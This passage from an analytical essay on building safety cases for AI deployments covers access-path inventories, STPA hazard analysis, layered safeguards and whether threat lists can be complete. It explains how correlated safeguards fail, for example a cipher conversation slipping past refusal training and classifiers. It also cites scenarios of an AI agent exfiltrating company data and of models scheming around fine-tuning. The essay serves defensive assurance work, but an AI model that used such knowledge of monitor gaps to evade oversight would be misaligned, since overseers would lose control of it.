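      - A tool that examines code without running it found none, or someone showed that every warning was a false alarm. (Evidence: the tool's output and a record of how each warning was resolved.)
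      - The system rejected or safely handled every invalid input that testers gave it. (Evidence: test results.)

This branch includes no attacker. Training makes the flaw less likely and the other three measures are checks for it, but none of them proves that it is absent. Goodenough and colleagues suggest that one of the three checks may be enough for a minor flaw, while a developer might want two or all three for a serious one.

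Judging which defects are serious, though, requires thinking about attackers. Goodenough and colleagues make this point too, and want a comprehensive case to include an analysis of the threats and of the damage a successful attack would do, or at least to be written with that analysis at hand.

The method works well for buffer overflows because engineers know exactly what one is and have tools that search for it. Much of an AI deployment, including the logins, customer settings and logs, is ordinary software that can be checked in the same way. The method is harder to apply to the model itself because no tool can scan an assistant's weights and list every request that will get past its refusal training. The developer has to rely mostly on testing to find those requests.

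### An inventory of access paths

In the running example, people can reach the assistant through a public interface, enterprise accounts and an internal tool. A developer could begin a case organised around weaknesses by filling in a table row for each of these routes. All the figures here are invented. The detection rate is the chance that a classifier or a reviewer flags a session in which someone is seeking harmful help.

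| Access path | Who can use it | Share of traffic | Safeguards | Detection rate | Delay before anyone acts | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Anyone with a free account | 90% | Refusal training, classifiers, bans | 95% | Minutes | Harmful projects split into innocent-looking questions; new accounts opened after a ban |
| Enterprise accounts | Customers' staff and the users of their products | 9% | Refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans | 90% | One day | Stolen logins; customers whose normal work resembles misuse |
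| Internal tool | Named staff | 1% | Staff logins, lighter filtering, logs | 20% | One week | Most of what the model can do, for anyone who can log in |

Each row then has to support a claim. The third row contradicts the claim that a reviewer sees suspicious sessions on the internal tool soon enough to act. Suppose an employee misuses the tool once a day, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each time, regardless of earlier misses. The chance that the first five sessions all go unnoticed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if the reviewer flags the employee on the first day, the employee keeps access for another week.

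The developer can discover this without knowing who might misuse the tool or why. It would be easy to miss in a summary, because the traffic-weighted average detection rate is 93.8%. If attackers can choose their path, that average is a poor guide to how often they would be detected.

The developer can repair the row either by improving the monitoring or by reducing what someone gets by reaching the tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several claims of the second kind. An access-limited claim is that the system cannot reach certain networks or data, and a tool-limited claim is that it can run only approved tools. If the internal tool had no internet connection and could not execute code, an unnoticed session would be less dangerous, although the user could still ask for harmful advice.

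These claims are also easier to check than claims about refusals. Lee and colleagues separate limits that engineers impose from outside, such as a disabled connection or a filter, from limits that depend on the model's trained behaviour. An engineer can inspect the network configuration to see whether a connection exists. To test a claim that the assistant will refuse, people have to try to make it comply.

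### Finding weaknesses systematically

The last column is the weakest part of the table because it contains only what the author happened to think of. AI developers' own methods may not be much better. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

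Engineers in aviation, rail and carmaking already use one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws the whole organisation as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs. Each controller gives instructions to a process and gets feedback from it. The analyst then asks how each instruction could go wrong.

Mylius applies STPA to a scenario from an earlier safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. An AI company uses an agent built on a language model for internal research. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. One of the instructions in the analysis is the order to shut the deployment down, which goes through STPA as follows:

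1. **Losses.** The analyst lists the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system won't accept. Mylius lists six and pursues the unauthorised loss of intellectual property.
2. **Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, that the agent must not send such data.
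3. **Control actions.** These are the instructions in the analyst's drawing. In this one, the "blue team", the developers who run the safeguards, shuts down the deployment.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers what happens if the instruction is missing, does harm, comes at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong time. The blue team might fail to shut down during a theft, shut down when there is no theft, delay, or keep the deployment closed for too long. Mylius pursues the delay.
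5. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why the unsafe action might happen. In Mylius's scenario, the team detects an attempted theft but keeps the agent running because of competitive pressure to finish important research.

Mylius gives several causes for this last step. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough while the task finishes. Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and the decision-maker underestimates how harmful a theft would be compared with a delay.

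A test of the monitors would not have revealed any of this, because the monitors worked. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly, because of the surrounding conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses one such hazard, in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. In the running example, this could happen if the developer upgraded the assistant but not the classifiers, which would still pass their old tests. The paper proposes a constraint requiring the system to detect any such mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

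### Turning the analysis into claims

Mylius also shows how to turn STPA results into a safety case. The author reverses each finding so that it becomes a claim that something bad does not happen. For the shutdown example, the claims might read as follows, with each one resting partly on the next:

1. The agent is safe to use for internal research.
2. The company does not lose intellectual property through the agent.
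3. The agent does not send sensitive data to outsiders.
4. The blue team shuts down the deployment when it needs to.
5. The blue team does not delay after an attempted theft.
6. Competitive pressure does not cause a delay.

The evidence at the bottom of the safety case has to show that the company has dealt with the cause. A good start would be a written rule that lets the engineer on duty shut down the agent without a manager's approval, along with records of timed drills. The rule alone would be weak evidence, because in Mylius's scenario people override a protocol that already exists.

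This is a small part of Mylius's example, which has 18 hazards and control actions numbered up to at least 24. An analyst asks four questions about each action, so they have at least 96 combinations to consider before looking for any causes.

STPA still considers threats. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, a version for security that moves the focus from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. An analyst using it considers deliberate attacks only at the end, as possible causes of an unsafe action. Mylius instead assumes that threat modelling has already produced the list of hazards. A developer that starts this way could carry a gap in its threat model into a case organised around weaknesses.

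There is little evidence that STPA works better than a good workshop. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months on it part-time and found defects. By Google's own estimate, doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services. Mylius's own analysis does find human and organisational causes that a list of safeguards would probably omit, but it doesn't compare STPA with another method, and he accepts that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. He recommends a trial on a real deployment, using information from its developers.

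The method also takes time and produces no probabilities. Mylius responds that analysts can concentrate on the losses they care about most, and that expert judgement may be the best option where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This is a reasonable defence of STPA as a way of finding weaknesses, but STPA does not help a developer show that risk is below a numerical limit.

### Several safeguards on one path

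Most access paths have more than one safeguard, so the author also has to explain how they combine. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a layered argument, the author divides the claim among parts of the system, such as data, model and human oversight, and shows that each meets its own standard. In a barrier argument, the author shows that several independent safeguards stand in the way of the harm. If the automated filters fail, for example, a human reviewer may still catch the problem.

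In the layered argument, every part must meet its standard, so one failure undermines the top claim, whereas the top claim of a barrier argument can survive failures as long as at least one barrier stops each attack. This tolerance of failures makes the barrier argument attractive to developers, and Shah and colleagues rely on the same idea, defence in depth, in their plans for preventing misuse.

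The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares defence in depth to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. None is fully effective, but together they reduce infections substantially. The report also warns that defence-in-depth methods are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The basic calculation is simple. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, then

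P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose the public interface has three layers: refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the same multiplication reduces the chance of a safety failure to one in ten billion, provided that the failures are independent.

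The layers' misses may well not be independent. An attacker could persuade the assistant to hold the whole conversation in a cipher that its refusal training doesn't cover and neither classifier can read, and all three layers would then miss the attack. If every attack that beats one layer beats the other two, the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as for one layer alone.

Even a small share of such attacks greatly raises the combined miss rate. Suppose a share c of attacks beats all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so its miss rate on the remaining attacks is q = (0.1 − c)/(1 − c), and the combined miss rate is c + (1 − c)q³.

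| Attacks that beat every layer | Each layer's own miss rate | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If just 1% of attacks beat everything, the combined miss rate is more than ten times what multiplication predicts. Tests of the separate layers would look identical in all four rows. (In principle the combined rate could also be below 0.1%, if each layer happened to catch what the others missed, but a developer would need evidence for that too.)

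There is some experimental evidence of layers failing together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven defences against jailbreaks on one open-weight model, including text filters, a safety classifier, a prefix encouraging refusal and probes of the model's internal state. The experimenters measured correlation using φ, which is 0 when two layers' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the fifteen pairs they could measure, and attacks got past all the layers together more often than multiplying the layers' individual failure rates predicted.

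If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, for example, their combined miss rate is 0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9. That is 1% if the layers are independent, 3.7% if φ is 0.30, and 7.75% if φ is 0.75. These figures are only illustrative, since the real layers had their own miss rates and the experiment covered only single-message attacks.

Almost all of the correlation disappeared when the experimenters compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the layers failed together mostly because some attacks are hard for any defence to stop, and less because particular layers shared a flaw. The multiplication is still invalid, because the developer's attackers will not limit themselves to attacks of average difficulty.

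Using AI for more of the layers could make them more likely to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software built, defended and tested by AI, reports that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If the developer in the running example built its classifiers from the assistant and trained them all on the same jailbreaks, it would have little reason to assume that they fail independently. An identity check doesn't depend on reading the request, so it is more likely to fail for different reasons.

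A barrier argument therefore needs a test that runs the same attacks against the whole stack and counts those that get past every layer. This takes far more testing than measuring one layer. To claim with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success, and the attempts would have to resemble the attacks it expects. Multiplying three separately measured miss rates takes much less testing, which is a reason to be suspicious of a safety case that relies on it.

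### Protections tied to no particular threat

A developer may add protections without any particular attack in mind, such as closing an interface that nobody uses, requiring a physical security key for every staff login, or reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Security engineers call this hardening. Such measures are hard to place in a case organised by threat, because none of its branches requires them, but they fit easily in a case organised by weakness, under the access path they protect.

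Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly, who have written about security assurance cases at the University of York, argue for protections that close a path to all attackers. The developer doesn't know everyone who might attack, so such a protection may stop an attacker nobody had identified. The programmer training in *Arguing Security* is this type of protection, since it reduces coding defects regardless of who might have exploited them.

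A safety engineer is likely to object that every extra protection makes the system more complex, and that complexity causes failures. In safety engineering, this is a good reason to ask which hazard a feature addresses before adding it. The objection also applies to AI deployments. A log of every suspicious conversation may help reviewers, but it also collects the most dangerous answers in one place, where someone could steal them. An extra classifier run by an outside supplier lets that supplier's staff see the traffic, which adds another path to the inventory.

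The objection is much stronger against hardening that adds components than against hardening that removes them. Closing an unused interface or removing old logins makes the system simpler, so it has little downside. When a measure adds a component, the developer should have to show that the component doesn't create a worse problem than it solves. STPA offers a practical way to do this. The analyst adds the new component to the diagram and asks the same four questions about each instruction it gives or receives. For example, the analyst might find that an automatic account lock could lock out the reviewer during an incident.

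Developers know little about their attackers, so requiring a named threat for every protection would be too strict. But "more security can't hurt" is too weak an argument for a safety case, and an author who adds a component for that reason should expect a reviewer to ask what else it does.

### How much risk remains, and what to repair first

Suppose the developer has completed the access-path table and can make only one repair. It could raise detection from 95% to 97% on the public interface, or from 20% to 80% on the internal tool. The better choice depends on where the misuse happens, even though the internal tool has the more obvious weakness.

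If 10,000 misuse sessions a year were spread across the paths in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, the developer would currently miss 450 on the public interface, 90 on enterprise accounts and 80 on the internal tool. The public repair would catch another 180 sessions and the internal repair another 60. If instead 10% of misuse came through the internal tool, 9% through enterprise accounts and 81% through the public interface, the public repair would catch another 162 sessions and the internal repair another 600. The two repairs would catch the same number of extra sessions if about 3% of misuse came through the internal tool. The developer can't determine from an inventory of safeguards whether the real figure is above or below that.

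Counting sessions also treats them all as equally harmful. A missed session on the public interface might give a novice one vague answer before a ban, while one on the internal tool might give an expert a week of detailed help with few refusals. To compare them, the developer has to estimate what each person could do with the help and how much harm would follow. These are the attempts, success rates and damage in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, and a developer can't obtain them by auditing its own systems.

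The same gap affects the top claim, that the assistant adds less than a stated limit to expected harm. A developer could show that every path has a detection rate of 95% and still not know whether the remaining 5% amounts to ten failed attempts or one catastrophe. The developer could avoid this problem with a more modest top claim, such as that every known path meets a stated standard of detection and response. An auditor could check that claim, but someone would still have to explain to the decision-maker why the standard is high enough.

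## Whether a list of threats or a list of weaknesses can be shown to be complete

A reviewer will want to know what is missing from a developer's list, whether it lists threats or weaknesses. Johnston, the physical security specialist who distinguishes the two, thinks most organisations put their effort into the wrong list. His argument comes from guarding buildings and nuclear material, and only part of it applies to AI.

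### Johnston's case for studying weaknesses

Johnston argues that someone assessing threats is mostly guessing at the motives, goals and resources of people who are somewhere else and may not exist, while someone assessing weaknesses can walk round the building and try the lock. He thinks records of past incidents don't remove the guesswork, because they describe attackers who have already acted and miss the rare, catastrophic ones.

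A single repair can also protect against several threats. Replacing a bad lock helps against every intruder who might have picked it, including any the analyst never thought of. Johnston concludes that an organisation that makes a reasonable effort to repair its weaknesses is probably "in fairly good shape regardless of the Threats", which it has probably misjudged anyway. An organisation that understands its threats but not its weaknesses leaves attackers many ways in.

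This last step is the strongest claim, because Johnston means it to hold even if threats were easy to predict. It depends on reasonable effort removing most of the weaknesses an attacker could use. That is plausible for a building with a few dozen doors but much less so for an AI assistant, because a developer can fix every jailbreak its red team reports and still leave an unknown number that nobody has found.

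### The design basis threat

Nuclear security uses the opposite approach. A design basis threat describes the attacker a site must be able to withstand, such as how many people are in the group, what they carry and whether an employee helps them. The operator designs its security to defeat that attacker. In a force-on-force exercise, a team then plays the attacker and tries to get past the site's guards.

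In *Why Security Fails*, a 2015 Belfer Center blog post, Johnston accepts that designing security around real threats is common sense, but he objects to testing the result against the same threats. The design basis threat defines the problem the security is meant to solve, so he thinks using it to judge whether the security works is circular.

The charge is only partly right. The guards can lose an exercise, so a win is evidence that they can stop the specified attacker. But the exercise doesn't test whether the operator specified the right attacker, because nobody plays a different one. In a safety case, a win would reduce the estimated risk for one branch but not the risk from anything missing from the list. Clymer and colleagues' red team has the same limit, since its results concern only novices.

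Johnston's best-known example is the 2012 intrusion at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where an 82-year-old nun and her fellow protesters got deep into the site. The people responsible for its security already knew that anti-nuclear protesters might trespass, so the intrusion succeeded even though the threat was on the list. Johnston makes a similar point about a man who jumped the White House fence and entered through an unlocked front door, and about the cyberattacks on Target and Sony.

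These examples show that knowing about a threat is not enough to stop it. They don't show that threats matter less than weaknesses, because Johnston chose four prominent failures and has no count of the attacks that failed because someone foresaw them. Y-12 is a good argument against stopping at a list of threats, but a competent safety case author wouldn't stop there. A threat-organised case would have to claim that the protesters could not get through, and its author would need to examine the fences and alarms to support that claim.

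Johnston's complaint about red teams is more awkward for AI developers. He writes in the Belfer Center post that "red teaming" in the nuclear field often means an occasional pass-or-fail test of a few scenarios, run by unimaginative people with a conflict of interest. Clymer and colleagues address the conflict of interest by paying a bonus for bad news and barring shareholders. But their red team still works from a fixed set of requests along one route to harm, so a developer could follow all their rules and still run a narrow test.

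### Why a list of weaknesses still needs threats

The most obvious reply draws on Johnston's own admission that any large system has a "staggering number" of weaknesses. He uses that number to tell real assessments from false ones. A real assessment identifies dozens or hundreds of specific weaknesses, many of them cheap to repair. If an assessor produces a short table with invented rankings and expensive remedies, Johnston suspects that it is actually a threat assessment.

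A company can make inexpensive repairs, such as updating its antivirus software, without ranking them or asking who might attack. Expensive repairs need ranking because they compete for the same staff and money. The choice between improving detection on the public interface and on the internal tool, for example, depended on how much misuse came through each.

Johnston's point that a feature becomes a weakness only in combination with a method of attack creates a deeper problem for him, because a complete list of weaknesses then requires complete lists of both features and attack methods. Suppose an AI deployment has 40 features worth examining and security staff know of 25 methods of attack, which makes 1,000 combinations to consider. An engineer can check the 40 features against the real system, but nobody can confirm that the 25 methods are the only ones, and a 26th would add 40 combinations.

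Johnston's definition of a threat can include the general kind of attack, so his list of weaknesses depends partly on the list of threats he distrusts. To test whether a cipher hides a conversation from the classifiers, for example, the developer has to know that people can use ciphers this way, but not who they are or what they want. This still makes the developer's work easier, because attackers' methods are easier to study than their motives.

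Regulators have a further reason to want a specified attacker. They have to approve a site or refuse it, and a specified attacker gives them a test that the site can fail and lets them hold two sites to the same standard. A vulnerability assessment may not offer such a test. Johnston thinks it makes no sense to talk about "passing" one, because nobody can find every weakness or prove that they have. But when regulators specify an attacker, operators have little reason to prepare for any other.

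Johnston proposes an alternative he calls the Marginal Technique. The operator considers small and large changes to its security and adopts those that lower the risk, instead of trying to prove that the security is adequate. When assessors can't find any practical change that would reduce the risk significantly, the operator has "pretty good security". The search never really ends, because threats, technology and assets keep changing.

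This is sensible advice for running a site and doesn't require a claim that any list is complete, but it can't replace a safety case. An assistant with the best practical safeguards might still be too dangerous to release, and the Marginal Technique sets no limit on acceptable risk to compare it with. Whether assessors find an improvement also depends on how hard they look. Somebody must then judge whether a change lowers the risk, which requires considering threats. Johnston also says that good risk management needs both kinds of assessment.

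### Checking one list against another

Nobody can prove that either list is complete, so reviewers look for gaps. One way to find them is to compare the list with one made for another purpose, such as the system's security requirements. Each list might look reasonable on its own, and reviewers might notice a threat with no matching requirement only when they try to connect the two.

A developer can run this check in both directions. For each threat, it asks which safeguard is supposed to stop the attacker. For each access path, it asks which threats the author considered when judging the safeguards good enough. In the running example, the author might find that the lighter filtering on the internal tool matches only the threat of a dishonest employee, and so realise that nobody has considered an outsider with an employee's password. The check can't reveal a threat and the weakness it exploits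 if both are missing from the lists.

Another way is to go through the designers' assumptions. Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw (2018), in *Assumption-Driven Design*, trace this to the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, which security testers developed in the 1970s to organise attempts to break into computer systems. The testers look for places where the designers may have assumed too much about the system's security. The method suits safety cases well because the author has already written down many of the assumptions. If a safety case claims that no customer setting can switch off the classifiers, for example, testers can try the settings. The method works less well on assumptions that seemed too obvious to record.

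Outside reviewers can also make their own list. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) did this for a case in which Google DeepMind argues that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it could both act stealthily and understand its own situation. The reviewers mapped the routes to severe harm and looked for any that needed neither ability. They concluded that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm. More tests of stealth would not have revealed this, because the problem was in the theory the developer used to decide what to test. The reviewers recommend that others also do their own analysis and work out how any differences from the developer's analysis affect the case.

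Comparing two separate lists can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations when they mark the animals in one catch and count how many turn up in the next. Suppose the developer lists 20 access paths, outside auditors list 15, and 12 paths are on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the developer's 20, or 60%. If they also found about 60% of all paths, the total is about 25, since they listed 15. The two lists together contain 23, so about two paths are probably missing from both.

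This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every path was equally easy to find. A path that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other, so the true number of missing paths is likely to be higher. The problem is worse for threats because threat experts read the same papers and go to the same workshops, so two teams might produce identical lists of attackers only because they learned from the same people.

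Some reviewers judge only how thorough the search was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they publish a risk model for each kind of risk, and recommends that they show they made an adequate effort to map all possible routes to harm. Microsoft scored 0% for using and publishing risk models and 5% for risk modelling overall. Its framework mentioned "mapping" risks in general, but the graders found no evidence of a model for any particular risk, which left outsiders with nothing to check. Even a high score would show only that a company had searched carefully, which makes a serious omission less likely but can't rule one out.

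### Looking for defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed guidance on challenging a safety case for AI. It examines Goemans and colleagues' argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It starts from the concern that people writing a safety case want to show that the system is safe, and so tend to reach that conclusion. For instance, confirmation bias could lead a developer to pick test tasks that happen not to bring out a dangerous ability.

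Barrett and colleagues respond by giving other people the job of finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. The team writing the safety case first challenges its own draft, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who had no part in writing it then look for more defeaters, followed by outsiders such as evaluation companies or government agencies. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution partly cancel out. As evidence for outside review, they cite one that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A single example doesn't show how often such reviews work, but it illustrates well what a team convinced of its own system's safety can miss.

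They also provide a checklist for cyber misuse arguments. These are some of the entries that bear on completeness:

| Source of doubt | What the author should ask | Barrett and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reasoning | Does each step follow from the one below? | The author adds completeness claims wherever a step relies on having found every case |
| Circular reasoning | Does any evidence assume the conclusion? | Evaluators built a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability it measures |
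| Shifting terms | Do key words keep one meaning? | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the case than lower down |
| Unknown attackers | Does the case cover a wide enough range of people? | The author models insiders, organised criminals and persistent amateurs |
| Clashes between cases | Do the assumptions of separate cases fit together? | The author compares the AI case with the case for the infrastructure |
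| Familiar risks | Has anyone looked beyond the risks that come to mind first? | The author includes a threat that nobody discusses in the literature |

A reviewer can settle the first three items from the text of the case. For the last three, the checklist helps the author decide where to search, but gives no way to determine when the search is complete. An author could model insiders, criminals and amateurs, mark the item complete, and still miss a foreign intelligence service.

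Barrett and colleagues follow a method called Assurance 2.0, under which a claim stays "unsupported" until someone refutes the doubts about it, known as defeaters, and so does every claim above it. The RobotCorp example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has several unresolved defeaters in its table. One, rated high, is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that someone might break the rule restricting the safety and cybersecurity teams' use of the agent without anyone noticing. According to the accompanying text, open defeaters are not evidence that the case will fail, but show where it needs more evidence or argument. This is compatible with Assurance 2.0 as long as the company waits for that evidence before deploying.

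Waiting doesn't help, however, with the doubt that there may be a threat nobody has thought of, because this is true of every safety case and no evidence will ever refute it. Applied strictly, the rule would leave every case unsupported forever. Assurance 2.0 therefore lets the author treat some doubts as residual, meaning that the decision-maker accepts them after assessing how likely and how severe the harm is. But Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can convincingly assess an unforeseen harm. They suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could recover from an unforeseen attack. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that the developer's list is complete with the claim that the developer could cope if the list turned out to be wrong.

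Safety case authors will be tempted to dismiss awkward doubts without recording them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each doubt, or "defeater", with its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. A later reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption has changed. This is especially useful for judging whether a list is complete, because an attacker left out as unlikely may become more likely later.

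### What confidence figures can add

Barrett and colleagues also try to quantify confidence in a case, meaning the probability that the argument supports its claim, not the probability of harm. They compare this confidence to a weather forecaster's record of being right about 95% of the time when claiming that a day will be sunny.

If a claim C depends on subclaims S₁ to Sₙ, and on a side-claim W that those subclaims are together enough to establish C, then

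P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

provided that they are all independent. When an author divides a case by threats or by access paths, W is where the completeness claim goes.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with three subclaims about catching novel cyberattacks, including that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day and that the developer takes the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. With made-up confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the subclaims and complete confidence in W, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43.2%. If confidence in W were 70%, the result would fall to about 30%, and it could not exceed 70% even if testing made all three subclaims certain.

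A second method adds up the doubts. Here they are 40%, 10% and 20%, so confidence is at least 30%. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that this method is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together. When they are independent, multiplying the confidences gives the exact figure, and adding the doubts gives a lower one. Adding has the advantage of giving a valid lower bound however the doubts are related.

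High confidence is hard to reach with either method. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of a safety case with only seven parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ is about 0.952). A full safety case has many more parts. They expect developers would find such confidence very hard to achieve, particularly for claims about the future, though supporting the same claim with several different arguments could help. No expert could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that a list of attackers is complete.

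It is also unclear where the individual figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were all instances of GPT-4o-mini, a language model, playing roles such as economist or futurist. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

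The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' case would hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures, but because they all used the same model, this is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy. The calibration result adds little, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving middling answers to everything. With seven estimates within 11 percentage points of each other, a developer has little basis for choosing which doubt to tackle first.

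Barrett and colleagues value the process of producing the figures more than the figures, which seems right, because asking an expert for a probability on W makes it obvious that the case depends on W. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to make a case look more rigorous than it is.

### The criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that the problem starts before anyone looks for defeaters, because AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the methods that go with it. Papers on AI safety cases justify the approach by pointing to its use in dangerous industries. The York researchers say this justification fails if AI researchers don't also adopt those industries' methods.

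Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases defend a decision to deploy a finished model, largely by reporting that tests found nothing unacceptable. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. A case built on tests of the finished product can be no more complete than its list of things to test for, but a case that also covers design can include steps that removed a danger at its source, such as filtering weapons-related material out of the training data.

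They also find that AI researchers have no agreed way to decide which hazards to consider. An earlier paper by Clymer and other co-authors counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The York researchers ask whether a badly specified goal, which safety researchers already recognise as a hazard, counts only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. They would first identify hazards, then remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. A hazard log would record what the developer did about each hazard.

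One of their smaller criticisms is that, in Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This branch has to cover everything the author failed to foresee, so it needs an argument more than any other. Barrett and colleagues' subclaims about detection and shutdown show what such an argument could look like, and their 43.2% shows how weak it might be even with fairly generous figures.

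The York researchers' example doesn't solve the completeness problem either. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and under that claim they examine two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They say these are two of many, so the example is unfinished rather than wrong. Hazard analysis gives a developer a disciplined way to build a list, but the developer still has to argue that the list is long enough.

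Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The most natural defence is that developers most need help with the deployment decision, and that a case for one decision can become part of a larger case. The York researchers acknowledge that Clymer and his co-authors thought their framework could extend to training, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. The York researchers still object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the next.

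Other critics doubt the whole approach. The York paper cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about how much safety cases will help. Sceptics worry about their cost, and that they will give false assurance and have little effect on what companies do.

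### Testing the two completeness claims

The completeness claim in a weakness-organised case has two parts. The first is that the developer has listed every access path to its own systems. An engineer can test this by comparing the inventory with network traffic, working logins and computing bills, and a single unlisted service disproves it. Even an outsider can do this, without any theory about who might attack. The second part, that the developer has found every serious flaw on those paths, is much harder to test because it depends on knowing every method of attack. Testers can disprove it with one new jailbreak, but they can't prove it even if they search for years without finding one.

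The claim that a list of threats is complete is harder to test than the same claim about a list of weaknesses, because it depends mostly on what people the developer has never met know and intend. It is also hard to disprove. If a reviewer suggests an attacker who is not on the list, the developer can answer that such a person is unlikely to exist or wouldn't get far, and they may have no way to settle the disagreement. If the reviewer instead finds a login missing from a list of weaknesses, there is much less to dispute.

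A gap in the threat list is also harder to notice than a gap in the weakness list. If a developer leaves out an attacker, every test based on the list gives the same reassuring result as before, just as a nuclear site can keep passing exercises that simulate the wrong attacker. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring the outside world for novel attacks, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that this would catch them in time, because attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a flaw for long periods before anyone notices. The developer might not learn that its list was wrong even after the harm had begun. Any competent audit can find a forgotten access path, but someone else might find it first. Because no monitor covers that path, the developer might not notice its use until the next inventory.

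## What happens to each argument when attackers adapt

The industries that developed safety cases mostly had to deal with accidental faults. A valve in a chemical plant fails about as often after an engineer records its failure rate as it did before. People who want to misuse an AI assistant, however, can choose to attack where it is least closely monitored. The developer releases the assistant with a particular set of safeguards, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A safety case might therefore describe attackers and access paths correctly on the day of release and become wrong later as attackers respond to the safeguards.

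### Risk as a product of three numbers

In the 2000s, several methods for deciding which parts of US infrastructure to protect from terrorists relied on one formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" is used more narrowly than usual, to mean the probability of an attack. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. For example, a port might have a 10% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack might have a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack might kill 1,000 people. The risk for that year is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50 expected deaths.

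The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues has the same structure, since it multiplies the number of attempts by their chance of success and by the damage from each success. The access-path table in the running example has information only about the chance of success.

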